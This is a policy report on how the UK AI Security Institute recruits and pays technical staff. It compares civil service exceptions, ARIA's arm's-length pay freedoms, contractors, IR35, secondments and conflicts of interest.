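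AISI had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, so 15 is a substantial number. It is only an approximate count of six months' hiring, because six of the entries are dated 24 October 2025, after the period ended, and the Civil Service Commission leaves out people whose names are confidential. A further Commission list, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, covers October 2025 to March 2026.

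A research engineer can appear at Pay Band 2, the band for directors, because the Commission considers salary as well as grade. It evidently counts AISI's technical allowance as salary, since every base salary on AISI's 2025 scale was well below the £100,000 minimum for directors.

DSIT described similar staff by grade, which makes them look much more junior. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request listed five AISI technical staff whom it appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Four were senior executive officers and one was a Grade 7. If the Grade 7 was on AISI's Level 5, that person earned at least £105,000.

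DSIT's argument about rare skills is stronger for some of the 15 posts than for others. Few people in government could lead research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. But many departments employ software engineers and information security officers. AISI did not have to prove that every skill was rare, because Exception 1 depends on whether the appointment is urgent or short-term.

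It is harder for AISI to claim urgency as it gets older. By October 2025 it had been permanent for almost two years and was no longer setting up a new team. AISI also knows when its fixed-term contracts end, and could advertise some of those jobs in advance.

AISI also holds open competitions. It advertised for research scientists at £85,000 to £135,000 under the normal rules on merit, and planned to keep a list of suitable runners-up for 12 months. The Civil Service Commission lets departments appoint people from such a list to closely matching jobs without assessing them again. AISI could therefore hold one large competition a year and quickly appoint runners-up who were still available, without using exceptions.

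### What happens after 24 months

A specialist whom AISI appoints by exception has to leave after two years unless the Commission approves an extension or the specialist wins the job in an open competition. The Commission's rules let departments convert temporary appointments to permanent ones only in the two most junior grades, and only after a selection process the Commission has approved. AISI's technical staff are all in higher grades.

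Extensions seem fairly easy to get. In 2024-25 the Civil Service Commission received 49 requests to extend appointments at director level or on equivalent pay. It approved 41 as submitted and six in part, and refused two. But 82 per cent of these requests were for secondments and only about nine were for other kinds of appointment, so the figures are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat requests from AISI. For less senior or lower-paid staff, the Commission approved 216 of 233 requests to extend appointments beyond two years or an earlier agreed term, and refused four.

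An extension postpones the problem, because the specialist still has to win an open competition to get a permanent job. Two years of doing the work should help, but AISI would have to judge every applicant against the same criteria and choose the best.

AISI applied the ordinary civil service nationality rules in its research scientist advert and ruled out visa sponsorship. If it advertised a permanent job on the same terms, an American who had done that job for two years on a sponsored visa might not be eligible to apply.

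The first AISI appointments on the 2025 list date from April of that year, so they should end around April 2027. Anyone who joined in the summer of 2024 on a full two-year term reached the limit in the summer of 2026. AISI does not appear to have published how many of them stayed. These contracts also affect turnover, because some people will leave when their terms end even if they are happy with their pay.

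### Tests, nationality and vetting

Applicants for AISI's technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then do one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, one of them with AISI's leaders. Applicants for non-technical jobs send a CV, have two to four interviews and sometimes do a presentation or written task. AISI does not require candidates to use the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), a common way to structure answers in civil service interviews.

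Nationality matters much more for non-technical applicants. The law generally bars the civil service from employing "aliens", which the *Annex A nationality rules* define as people who are not British, Commonwealth or Irish citizens or British protected persons. Many Europeans are among the exceptions. According to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*, about three-quarters of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European Economic Area nationals, and the rest are reserved for UK nationals.

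AISI applies the ordinary rules to its non-technical jobs, so applicants need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in Britain, settled status as an EU citizen or some other qualifying status. For technical jobs, it says it can hire people of almost all nationalities and sponsor visas, but it does not explain the legal basis on its careers page. It may rely on certificates under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, which allows a minister, with the Treasury's consent, to authorise a foreign national's employment.

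Security vetting can rule out people whom AISI could otherwise employ. Some jobs need no vetting, but a Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the most thorough check, usually requires at least ten. An engineer who had just moved from California could therefore start immediately in a job without vetting, but might have to wait two years for one that needed Security Clearance. A class approval does not remove these requirements, because it changes only how AISI selects people.

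### Patronage and the safeguards against it

Without open competition, managers or ministers may appoint people they know. This became a political argument in the summer of 2024, when several people with links to the Labour Party got senior civil service jobs soon after the party won the general election. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reports that the Commission launched two reviews in response. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to another information request said that its number of exceptions that summer was typical, and that many were for AISI's technical staff.

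The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) counted 550 appointments that departments had made under their own authority in July and August 2024, about half as many as the previous year's figures suggested. The Commission was "largely satisfied" with departments' procedures and found two minor breaches of the rules, both concerning records.

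It also criticised departments that had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold an open competition sooner. The same question applies to AISI, since all 15 of its appointments on the 2025 list were for the maximum term. AISI could reasonably say that few researchers would leave a company for a six-month contract, but it could appoint someone for two years and advertise the permanent job after the first year.

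Favouritism at AISI is more likely to come from professional connections than from party politics. Its field is small, and several of its senior recruits came from the same few companies, so interviewers will often know the candidates. In an open competition, panel members must declare any prior knowledge of applicants, and the department must record how it dealt with conflicts of interest. Technical interviews should stop AISI from appointing a friend who can't do the work, but they are less useful for finding out whether someone the interviewers don't know would have done it better.

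Some of the 15 people appointed by exception may still have answered a public advert and competed with other applicants. AISI advertises technical jobs on its own website, and the Commission's list does not show how AISI found each person.

Publishing the names of well-paid appointees is a useful safeguard in a small field, because other researchers can judge whether those appointees are qualified. Since October 2024 the Commission has published individual approvals monthly rather than yearly, and it publishes appointments under class approvals every six months. But the published information covers only people whose grade or salary reaches Pay Band 2. AISI's Level 3 and 4 recruits earn too little to appear, and in 2024 DSIT withheld the names of its more junior appointees as personal data.

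The Civil Service Commission checks the appointment of these lower-paid recruits mainly by auditing a small sample. A full audit in 2024-25 covered six exceptions per department. The Commission rated DSIT "fair", the second-highest of four ratings. It rated the Cabinet Office, now AISI's parent department, "needs improvement", a rating it gave to only five of the other 38 organisations that had full audits. Across government, the serious breaches it found included appointing people above the salary threshold without approval and extending appointments beyond the permitted term. AISI has many highly paid staff on two-year contracts, so its new department will have to take care to avoid both.

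Controls have since improved, but unevenly. The Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 review, reports that 52 per cent of the 70 organisations the Commission regulates had fully adopted the review's recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, now reviews each appointment three months before it expires, so that managers have time to plan for a successor.

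Most of the public evidence that AISI's class approval works well comes from the Commission, which designed it with AISI. Better evidence should be available when the two-year terms end. If specialists appointed by exception regularly win open competitions for their own jobs, AISI probably chose well, even allowing for their advantage over outsiders. If the Commission keeps extending their contracts instead, AISI will be using temporary appointments to staff a permanent institution.

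## Paying through an arm's-length body: the example of ARIA

AISI works within civil service rules, with exceptions that let it pay researchers more and appoint some of them quickly. Ministers can avoid many of those rules by employing scientists in an arm's-length body, which has its own staff and pay policy. They did this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific research that could bring large benefits but may well fail. ARIA's chief executive earns more than twice the maximum salary for AISI's director, but pay at the two bodies is much closer at lower levels.

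### Why ARIA is separate

Ministers wanted ARIA to choose its own research. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out ARIA's relationship with its sponsoring department at the time, promises "maximum autonomy" over projects, procedures and culture. ARIA needed only one business case for its entire first multi-year budget. It also decides what to announce and when.

A separate employer also makes it easier to stop high pay from spreading. A salary of £380,000 at ARIA sets a weaker precedent than the same salary in a department would, because ARIA's pay policy does not cover the department's staff.

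Separate status also gives staff some protection from reorganisation. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) prevents the government from dissolving ARIA for ten years and requires the approval of both Houses after that. When the Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, ARIA lost its sponsor department but its staff kept the same employer. AISI's staff moved to the Cabinet Office, which has different pay ranges.

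### What the Act says about hiring and pay

The Act states that ARIA is not a servant or agent of the Crown, so its employees are not civil servants. This means the Civil Service Commission's rules do not apply to it, including the two-year limit on most appointments without open competition. ARIA says it still appoints people on merit after fair and open competition, but it can design the competition and choose the length of the contract. The main exception is the chief executive, who can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

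Ministers kept more power over pay than over appointments. The Secretary of State set the first chief executive's pay. The chair sets the pay of later chief executives and other executive members of the board, after consulting the non-executives and with the Secretary of State's consent. ARIA sets everyone else's pay, also with the Secretary of State's consent. A minister can veto an executive's appointment only on national security grounds, but the Act does not restrict the reasons for refusing a salary. In principle, a minister with no grounds to veto a candidate could still refuse the pay needed to attract them.

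ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) differs slightly, stating that the Secretary of State sets the chief executive's pay. The Act gives the minister that power only for the first chief executive, Ilan Gur, whom Kathleen Fisher succeeded in February 2026. The difference may matter little in practice, since the minister has to agree to the salary either way.

Under the framework agreement, ARIA should also try to keep to public sector pay norms, such as the Cabinet Office's annual limit on pay rises. The guidance on senior civil service pay does not cover ARIA's senior staff, but the Treasury's control on high salaries does, and ARIA needed a special agreement to bypass it.

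### The exemption for 24 jobs

In September 2022 the Chancellor allowed ARIA to pay 24 people more than the Treasury's threshold without seeking approval for each one. The permission lasts ten years. It covers four executives, including the chief executive, and 20 programme managers, scientists or heads of unit.

These terms are more generous than the Treasury's usual delegations, which last perhaps three years. The usual ban on paying anyone more than the chief executive would be an obstacle for AISI, but it would matter little at ARIA, whose chief executive earns at least £380,000.

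ARIA does not seem to have used all 24 places. Three-quarters of its staff earned £140,000 or less in 2025-26, so about 20 people earned more than that, and fewer earned above £174,000. The increase in the threshold from £150,000 in 2025 also helped, since a salary of £160,000 no longer takes up a place.

The four executive places could run out sooner. At the end of March 2026, three ARIA executives had annualised salaries above the £174,000 threshold, and ARIA was recruiting four more executives: a chief financial officer, a chief operating officer, a chief translation officer and a chief science and technology officer. If all four earned more than the threshold, ARIA would have seven executives for four places. It would have to count some of them among its scientists or heads of unit, or ask the Treasury for approval.

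### What ARIA pays

The table compares ARIA's 2025-26 pay with two of AISI's 2026 technical levels. ARIA's executive figures are annualised, and its median and upper-quartile figures assume the basic pension contribution of 5 per cent. AISI's figures leave out any bonus.

| Job | Salary | Performance pay | Employer pension contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA chief executive | £380,000 to £385,000 | £40,000 to £45,000 | £19,000 | £440,000 to £445,000 |
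| ARIA deputy chief executive | £295,000 to £300,000 | £30,000 to £35,000 | £15,000 | £345,000 to £350,000 |
| ARIA Chief AI Scientist | £255,000 to £260,000 | £25,000 to £30,000 | £13,000 | £300,000 to £305,000 |
| ARIA chief of staff | £145,000 to £150,000 | £15,000 to £20,000 | £7,000 | £170,000 to £175,000 |
| AISI Level 7 | £145,000 | | £21,613 | £166,600 |
| ARIA upper quartile | £140,000 | | £7,000 | £147,000 |
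| AISI Level 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | | £13,719 | £98,700 to £108,700 |
| ARIA median | £92,925 | | £4,646 | £97,600 |

Annualised figures can differ from what people received. The deputy chief executive's actual salary for the year was £205,000 to £210,000, probably because they were promoted to that job only two weeks before the year ended.

ARIA's freedom over pay shows mainly in its most senior roles. Its Chief AI Scientist, Ant Rowstron, who spent more than two decades at Microsoft, has a package about 80 per cent larger than AISI's Level 7. The chief executive's performance pay alone is well above the £25,000 limit on a senior civil servant's bonuses. But ARIA's upper-quartile package is £19,600 less than Level 7, and its median package is slightly smaller than the lowest one at AISI's Level 4.

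The comparison is rough because ARIA's figures include its finance, legal and communications staff, while AISI's levels cover only technical jobs. Few of AISI's specialists are likely to reach Level 7. ARIA's programme directors, who design and run its research programmes, would be a better match for AISI's senior researchers, but the accounts do not show their pay separately.

The jobs also differ. ARIA mostly pays other people to do research. It has committed more than £500 million to programmes involving over 200 teams in universities and companies, while its own staff cost £10.4 million in 2025-26. A few very high salaries therefore add little to its costs. AISI's specialists do much of the research themselves, so it would need to pay such salaries to far more people. Paying 100 of them £255,000 each would cost £25.5 million, or 39 per cent of the £66 million annual budget AISI listed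 in mid-2026.

High pay did not prevent ARIA from recruiting internationally, and may have helped. Fisher had run a large office at DARPA, the American defence research agency on which British ministers partly modelled ARIA. ARIA reported hundreds of highly qualified applicants for the job. Her salary is in the same £5,000 band as her predecessor's, and it is impossible to know whether a lower salary would have attracted her.

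### Staff turnover at ARIA

ARIA's workforce grew from 50.3 to 81.5 full-time equivalents in the year to March 2026, and its staff turnover rose from 7.5 per cent to 17.3 per cent. If ARIA calculated these rates from its average number of staff, about 12 people left in 2025-26, compared with about three the year before.

ARIA counts people whose fixed-term contracts or secondments ended as leavers, so the rise is not good evidence that staff were unhappy with their pay. In 2024-25 ARIA was two years old, so few long contracts would have expired. Its fixed-term staff grew from 12.8 full-time equivalents in March 2025 to 29.8 in March 2026, so more departures will follow.

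However, ARIA changed its chief executive and lost its chief finance and operating officer within six weeks of each other. It now lists changes in key personnel among its three main operational risks. To reduce the risk, it has written standard role descriptions and process maps and arranged for agencies to supply temporary cover.

### Other bodies outside the civil service grades

The Treasury employs specialists in corporate finance through UK Government Investments (UKGI), a company it wholly owns and mostly funds. UKGI advises departments on deals and oversees some state-owned businesses. It began work in 2016, when two earlier bodies merged, and its staff come from both the civil service and the private sector.

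UK Government Investments (UKGI) can make a financial case for its staff that AISI cannot. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025‑26* (2026) estimates that UKGI saved departments about £21.4 million in advisers' fees, based on what they would have paid under the government's framework contracts. UKGI's own funding that year was £26.6 million. Investment banks and consultancies sell similar advice, so there is at least a market price for comparison. Much of AISI's work has no market price, especially tests that depend on access to unreleased models.

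UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, is an arm's-length body with its own pay system, but it still pays some specialists through allowances. UKRI's *pay and reward policy* lists "role based specialist allowances", which resemble AISI's technical allowance in form. Even with its own pay scales, UKRI evidently needed to pay staff in some jobs more than their grade allowed.

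### What a new legal form would change at AISI

AISI cannot currently force companies to share their models. Parliament could give it that power by law without moving it out of the Cabinet Office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile the voluntary arrangement can be. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. A law on access would not change pay, because AISI's staff would still be civil servants.

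AISI could also become an executive agency, which has its own chief executive and accounts but still employs civil servants. It would gain some control over its budget and could negotiate its own pay award, but the limit on pay increases would be calculated from its own paybill instead of a large department's. If AISI's paybill were £15 million, the 3.5 per cent limit on annual increases would allow £525,000 for all its staff, and the quicker route for small groups would raise that to less than £675,000. Giving 100 specialists an extra £10,000 each would cost £1 million and would need a minister's agreement. A department with a paybill of £200 million could fit the same £1 million within its £7 million limit if it were willing to give other staff slightly less.

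A statutory body like ARIA could pay much more if the Treasury agreed. With the same exemption for 24 people, AISI could raise the salaries of 24 senior researchers from £145,000 to £255,000. This would cost £2.64 million a year, or 4 per cent of its mid-2026 budget, plus employer taxes and pension costs. Its director would also need a large pay rise if the Treasury applied its usual rule that nobody may earn more than the chief executive.

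Ministers could also set up a company, as the Treasury did with UKGI. A company can have its own contracts and pay scales, but if it counts as central government, the Treasury's control on high salaries still applies. Creating one may still require legislation, since the Treasury funds UKGI under powers in the Enterprise Act 2016.

AISI could make some use of ARIA's freedom without changing its own status. The two bodies signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025, and ARIA already funds research on AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI and ARIA work together on problems such as how to verify what AI developers are doing. A university or company that won ARIA funding could employ researchers on its own terms. This would help AISI get research done, but it would not help it fill jobs that depend on access to companies' unreleased models.

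### Losing the civil service pension

ARIA contributes 5 per cent of salary to its employees' pensions. Its employees, unlike members of the civil service scheme, bear the risk that their pension investments perform badly. If AISI adopted ARIA's scheme and left pay unchanged, the employer's contribution for a Level 7 specialist would fall from £21,613 to £7,250.

AISI's non-technical staff would lose more, because they earn a pension on their whole salary. At the advertised minimum salary of £69,675, the head of finance's pension contribution would fall from about £20,200 to £3,500. This £16,700 loss is larger than the Level 7 specialist's, although the finance job pays less than half as much.

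A separate AISI could use the savings to raise salaries. At the top of Level 4, for example, it could pay £103,500 instead of £95,000 without increasing the combined cost of salary and pension. That might suit a researcher on a two-year contract who is comparing cash salaries, but it would be less attractive to someone planning a career in government. Ministers could instead try to keep AISI's staff in the civil service pension scheme, but then there would be no savings to spend on salaries.

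### Distance, disruption and openness

AISI is now unusually close to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a team in the Prime Minister's new office that leads the government's AI strategy. In November 2026, AISI's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI's staff also work with national security officials on subjects such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which is easier when everyone belongs to the same organisation.

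Separation would not necessarily end this. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. ARIA must have a vetted national security adviser and obey any national security directions from ministers. But a separate AISI would need formal agreements on sharing secret information, and its leaders would have to work harder to hear about decisions before ministers made them.

It would also need its own board and corporate staff. The direct costs of governance are small. In 2025-26, ARIA paid £127,000 in fees to non-executives and independent members, and £70,000 for its audit. Finance, legal and recruitment teams cost more, and an organisation of AISI's size would have few researchers to spread that cost across.

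The Institute for Government warns that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and cause a lot of uncertainty for civil servants. Moving a single institute would cost far less, but its staff would still have to wait for new contracts and pension terms. AISI has already changed departments once in 2026.

ARIA's status has mixed effects on openness. Each year it publishes its executives' salaries in £5,000 bands and the pay of its median and quartile employees, all checked by the government's auditor. AISI publishes job adverts but no comparable account of what its staff earn. But ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. DSIT had to answer requests using information it already held about ARIA, but ARIA did not have to supply more. DSIT disclosed the grades of AISI's early appointees in response to a freedom of information request, and a law for AISI modelled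 on ARIA's would make similar details harder to obtain.

The government has recently brought other bodies back into departments. DSIT absorbed Building Digital UK, which extends broadband and mobile coverage, in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Making AISI independent would go against that trend, and ministers would need a better reason than pay to do it.

Pay is a weak reason to make AISI a separate body, because the Treasury could allow higher salaries without a new law. Parliament created ARIA as a separate employer, but the Chancellor gave it the right to pay 24 people above the threshold, in a decision that expires in 2032. Without that decision, the Treasury would have had to approve Rowstron's salary as it would for a civil servant. The Chancellor could give AISI a similar exemption while it remained in the Cabinet Office, though it would be harder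 to explain to the rest of the department why some of their colleagues could earn £255,000.

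## Using contractors, consultancies and secondees instead

If nobody suitable will take a job at civil service pay, a manager can bring in a specialist who isn't on the department's payroll. This is usually quicker than permanent recruitment, but it can cost much more, and some of these specialists return to companies whose products the government assesses.

### Four ways to bring in outsiders

Day-rate contractors work inside the department, often doing the same job as permanent colleagues. The Cabinet Office classes them, along with agency workers, as contingent labour. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) sets out the Cabinet Office's definitions, under which consultants should advise on a defined project and stay out of routine work. Consultancy firms also sell managed services, in which they run a whole process, such as IT support, with their own staff.

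A department can also borrow a secondee from another employer, or pay an outside body to find the experts, employ them and manage their work.

| Route | Who pays the specialist | Who directs the work | Where the knowledge goes | Who handles tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-rate contractor | The department, often through an agency | The department | Leaves with the contractor unless staff learn it | The department decides whether the IR35 tax rules apply |
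| Managed service | The firm, from the department's fee | The firm | Stays mostly with the firm | The firm |
| Secondee | The home employer, which the department reimburses | The department | Returns to the home employer, apart from confidential information | The home employer |
| Outside body | The body, from the contract price | The body | Stays with the body, apart from what it publishes | The body |

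The approval a department needs depends on how it classifies the work. Under controls introduced in 2024, its permanent secretary must approve consultancy that costs £100,000 or lasts three months, and a minister must approve it at £600,000 or nine months. The Cabinet Office examines contracts of any kind above £20 million. In 2022 it began requiring departments to get its approval for contractors who charged £1,000 a day or more. Civil service law treats secondments as exceptions to open competition.

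These categories overlap because one firm may supply advice, a managed service and temporary staff under a single contract. The Home Office told the National Audit Office that its largest consultancy engagement was a £51 million mobile communications programme, which included services not traditionally considered consultancy.

The auditors advise departments to write into each contract what civil servants will learn and how, and to start the teaching well before the project ends. This would matter a great deal in AI testing, because a department that buys a test of one model without learning how to run it has to pay again when the next model comes out.

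### IR35

Many contractors work through their own companies, which can reduce the tax they pay. The off-payroll working rules, usually called IR35, are meant to make them pay broadly the same income tax and national insurance as employees. According to DavidsonMorris' *IR35 Changes 2026*, the rules date from 2000, and in April 2017 the government made public bodies, rather than the contractors they hired, responsible for deciding whether the rules applied.

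The department must give the contractor its decision and the reasons. The decision applies to one contract only, so the same engineer can be inside IR35 at one department and outside it at another. According to the tax authority's guidance, *Off-payroll working for agencies*, an agency that supplies a contractor who is inside IR35 normally deducts the tax and pays the employer's national insurance.

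The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) engaged 253 off-payroll workers at £245 a day or more in 2025-26, and placed 214 of them inside IR35. Contractors inside IR35 pay tax much as employees do but earn no civil service pension, so they have good reason to ask for a higher daily rate.

A consultancy deducts tax from its own employees' pay. If it hires freelancers to deliver a fully outsourced service, it normally has to decide their IR35 status itself. Secondees stay on their home employer's payroll, so nobody usually has to decide their IR35 status.

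### The State of Digital Government Review

DSIT's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) is the fullest account of the government's reliance on outside technologists. DSIT surveyed more than 500 technical and non-technical leaders in 120 public organisations, collected 17 further datasets and spoke to more than 65 people and groups inside and outside government. It took its spending figures largely from suppliers' invoices for 2023, and its pay comparison from the recruitment company Hays.

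Bain & Company carried out the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. As a consultancy, Bain had little commercial reason to exaggerate the government's overuse of consultants.

Private employers paid more in all eight roles that DSIT compared:

| Role | Civil service pay gap | Gap as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical architect | £30,000 | 36% |
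| Product manager | £25,000 | 35% |
| Development operations engineer | £25,000 | 35% |
| Business analyst | £24,000 | 37% |
| Cyber specialist | £23,000 | 35% |
| Test engineer | £15,000 | 27% |
| Software developer | £5,000 | 10% |
| Infrastructure engineer | £5,000 | 9% |

The digital and data pay framework at best partly explains why the gaps differ between roles. Its first six roles included software developers and infrastructure engineers, who had the smallest gaps, but also technical architects, who had the largest gap in pounds. The figures are averages across British regions and leave out machine learning researchers, whose pay is probably further from civil service levels than that of any of these roles.

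DSIT also reported that half of digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2019, though elsewhere in the review it described the 2024 figure as the share of advertised roles left unfilled. DSIT's figures are still better evidence of worsening recruitment than those from the auditors and MPs, because DSIT tracked the civil service's success rate over several years.

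The public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. Around £5 billion went on permanent staff and £14.5 billion on outside suppliers of labour and services. Contractors accounted for 12 per cent of the £26 billion, managed services for 25 per cent and IT consultants for 19 per cent. Some of the money for outside suppliers paid for services that no department would want to run itself. The roughly £3 billion spent on contractors is therefore a closer estimate of the cost of failing to recruit, since contractors work alongside permanent staff.

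Fewer than a third of the leaders surveyed thought the balance between internal staff and outsiders was cost-effective. The leaders blamed low pay, limits on staff numbers and the way the Treasury allocates money. Departments can often pay outside suppliers from capital budgets, which are easier to obtain than money for permanent salaries. A manager could therefore have the budget for a contractor but not for a cheaper employee.

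The government also needs expertise when it buys a service, because someone has to judge the supplier's work. Only 28 per cent of leaders thought their organisation could monitor suppliers properly. Spending on managed services exceeded the contracts' value by more than 50 per cent in 2023, partly because departments changed what they wanted. The environment department had no standing AI team, so it outsourced developing AI tools and then struggled to put them to use.

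The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency avoided some of these problems by training its own staff. It started moving digital work in-house in 2015, and by the time of the review its training programme was filling all its junior software and cloud engineering jobs. This works well for software engineers, but training a senior AI researcher this way would take far too long.

### What a contractor costs

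DSIT put the average annual cost of a digital contractor at £182,000, three times the £61,000 for a permanent employee. Contractors made up about 18 per cent of the combined workforce but 39 per cent of its cost.

The gap is smaller for a well-paid specialist. Suppose a department can hire a machine learning engineer as a contractor for £800 a day, including the agency's fee and any employer's national insurance but not VAT. Over 220 working days, that is close to the average contractor's cost in the review. The department could instead employ an engineer at Grade 7 outside London, with the Home Office's largest skills allowance. This example assumes that employer's national insurance for the employee is 14.4 per cent of pay, the share that DSIT and its public bodies paid for their permanent staff in 2025-26.

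| Yearly cost | Contractor | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 220 days at £800 | £176,000 | |
| Base salary | | £62,732 |
| Skills allowance | | £17,668 |
| Employer pension contribution | | £18,173 |
| Employer national insurance | | £11,600 |
| Total | £176,000 | £110,200 |

The contractor costs 60 per cent more, or £65,800 a year. Trendall reports a government plan to replace 7,000 outside staff with civil servants, which implies a similar figure of about £71,000 per person. DSIT's average of £61,000 covers permanent staff in all kinds of digital jobs, including junior ones, so replacing a senior contractor would probably not cut the cost by two-thirds.

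The contractor is cheaper if the department needs fewer than 138 days' work in the year. A contractor at £800 a day would cost less than a Level 7 specialist at AISI, whose salary, pension contribution and national insurance come to about £187,500 a year, or £852 a working day. But few people who could get a Level 7 job would work for £800 a day. At £1,000 a day, the contractor would cost £32,500 a year more.

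Contracts meant to fill a temporary gap can also last for years. Of the 253 off-payroll workers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in March 2026, 35 had been there for more than two years and nine for at least four. Based on the figures in the example, the contractor would cost £263,000 more than the employee over four years.

### Cutting consultancy

In July 2024 the Chancellor promised to stop non-essential spending on consultants and to halve future spending, saving £550 million in 2024-25. The 2025 Spending Review raised the target to more than £700 million a year by 2028-29.

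It will be hard to tell whether the government achieves the planned saving. The National Audit Office compared four sources on central government's spending on consultants in 2022-23 and found totals from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion. That gap is larger than the planned annual saving. Departments define consultancy in different ways, and can appear to save money by reclassifying their spending. For example, the Ministry of Defence's consultancy spending fell to £292 million in 2022-23, but the ministry had changed its categories in the preceding years.

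DSIT spent more on outsiders in 2025-26, the year after it criticised the public sector's dependence on them. Its accounts show that consultancy spending in the core department and its agencies doubled from £52 million to £104 million, while spending on temporary staff rose from £36 million to £92 million. DSIT took on new responsibilities that year, but its workforce grew by only 16 per cent. The accounts do not list AISI's share of these costs separately.

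The government removed one reason to use contractors in 2024, when it ended the cap on civil service numbers. Under the cap, a department could stay within its limit by hiring a contractor instead of an employee. The Institute for Government has welcomed the decision to control administrative budgets instead of headcount. But departments told auditors that pay restrictions and occasional hiring freezes still made it difficult to recruit and keep skilled staff.

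Ministers also closed an in-house alternative to private consultancies. The Government Consulting Hub, set up in 2021, had 70 to 100 staff who advised departments and charged them for the cost. The Cabinet Office shut it in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants. Germany's state-owned equivalent has more than 900 staff.

### The International AI Safety Report

AISI used an outside employer for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's risks. The institute runs the report's secretariat, but ministers appointed the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chooses the writers and oversees their work.

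In April 2025 DSIT announced that it would pay £720,000 to Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio led, for the 2025-26 edition. DSIT's contract notice, *International Resource* (2025), describes Mila's job as finding, employing and paying the technical specialists who would write the report, as well as designers and proofreaders. The contract was due to run from mid-May 2025 until the end of March 2026.

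DSIT awarded the contract without competition. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, which no other employer could arrange, and that Mila had the world's largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The first argument is strong once ministers had chosen Bengio as chair, but it means that their choice largely determined who got the contract. DSIT prepared a conflict of interest assessment.

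DSIT classed the work as research services. If it had classed the work as consultancy, a minister would have had to approve it under the 2024 controls because of its cost and length.

The arrangement let AISI use experts from abroad without fitting them into civil service grades or making them move to London. It suits a report because the results are public and independence from the British government makes them more credible. AISI could not easily outsource its main work in the same way, because an outside team would need each company's permission to test its unreleased models and would keep much of the skill that AISI wants to develop.

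### Secondments and fellowships

Secondments can be much cheaper than contractors. In the government's Digital Secondments Programme, launched in 2024, people from outside organisations work in a department for six to twelve months and stay on their employer's payroll. According to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), the department normally reimburses the employer for the cost, plus VAT, because it is in effect buying a service.

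The programme does not seem to have brought in many senior people. The Civil Service Commission lists group-approved appointments at director level or equivalent pay. Its list for April to September 2025 includes only one secondee from the programme, who joined GDS for six months. More junior secondees would not appear on the list.

DSIT has also run a fellowship for outside experts, who join its policy teams part-time for a year. The 2026-27 round, due to start in the autumn, offered placements for a frontier AI fellow and a senior AI engineer, among others. Applicants needed a link to a partner such as the Royal Society or techUK, the technology industry's trade body. One earlier fellow, an academic from the University of Plymouth, worked part-time in what was then the AI Safety Institute.

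DSIT said in its brochure for applicants that it would reimburse employers only up to the equivalent civil service pay. If a company lent it an engineer on £200,000 for two days a week, the engineer's time would cost the company £80,000 a year before pension and tax. DSIT would pay back less than £32,000 at the top of its 2025 Grade 6 range for London, leaving the company to cover more than £48,000. Few universities could afford that, so a scheme like this favours employers that expect to gain something from it.

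Meta, which develops the Llama AI models, has paid for a fellowship more directly. It gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to place experts in DSIT for a year from January 2026. The fellows remain employed by British organisations, which can reclaim up to £85,000 a year of each fellow's salary under the Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). At that rate, Meta's money would cover eight fellows. The government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* (2026) names five, who came from four universities and the Turing Institute.

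None of the five worked for Meta, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the fellows build tools with open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, and the government's launch announcement, *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* (2025), gave Meta's Llama as an example. Meta (2025) argued that open-source models would free the government from "closed systems from overseas companies". Meta's main competitors sell such systems, so Meta could benefit from the fellows' work without influencing any individual fellow.

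### Conflicts of interest

A secondee from an AI company would create a more serious conflict of interest at AISI, because they might learn how a rival's unreleased model performed or how AISI planned to test their employer's next one. AISI could keep them away from their employer's models, but information about rivals would be just as valuable to the employer, and keeping them away from both would leave them with little to do.

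Under the standard rules, secondees must declare shareholdings, business interests and any overlap between their two jobs, and the department must record how it deals with what they declare. They must also follow the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Act, and may not disclose confidential information when they return to their employer.

The business appointment rules can restrict former officials' new jobs for up to two years. But Government Digital and Data says secondees who return to their old job do not normally have to apply under these rules, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. For someone on loan from an AI company, going back to the old job is the main risk, because they will still know which tests AISI found useful even if they keep its documents secret.

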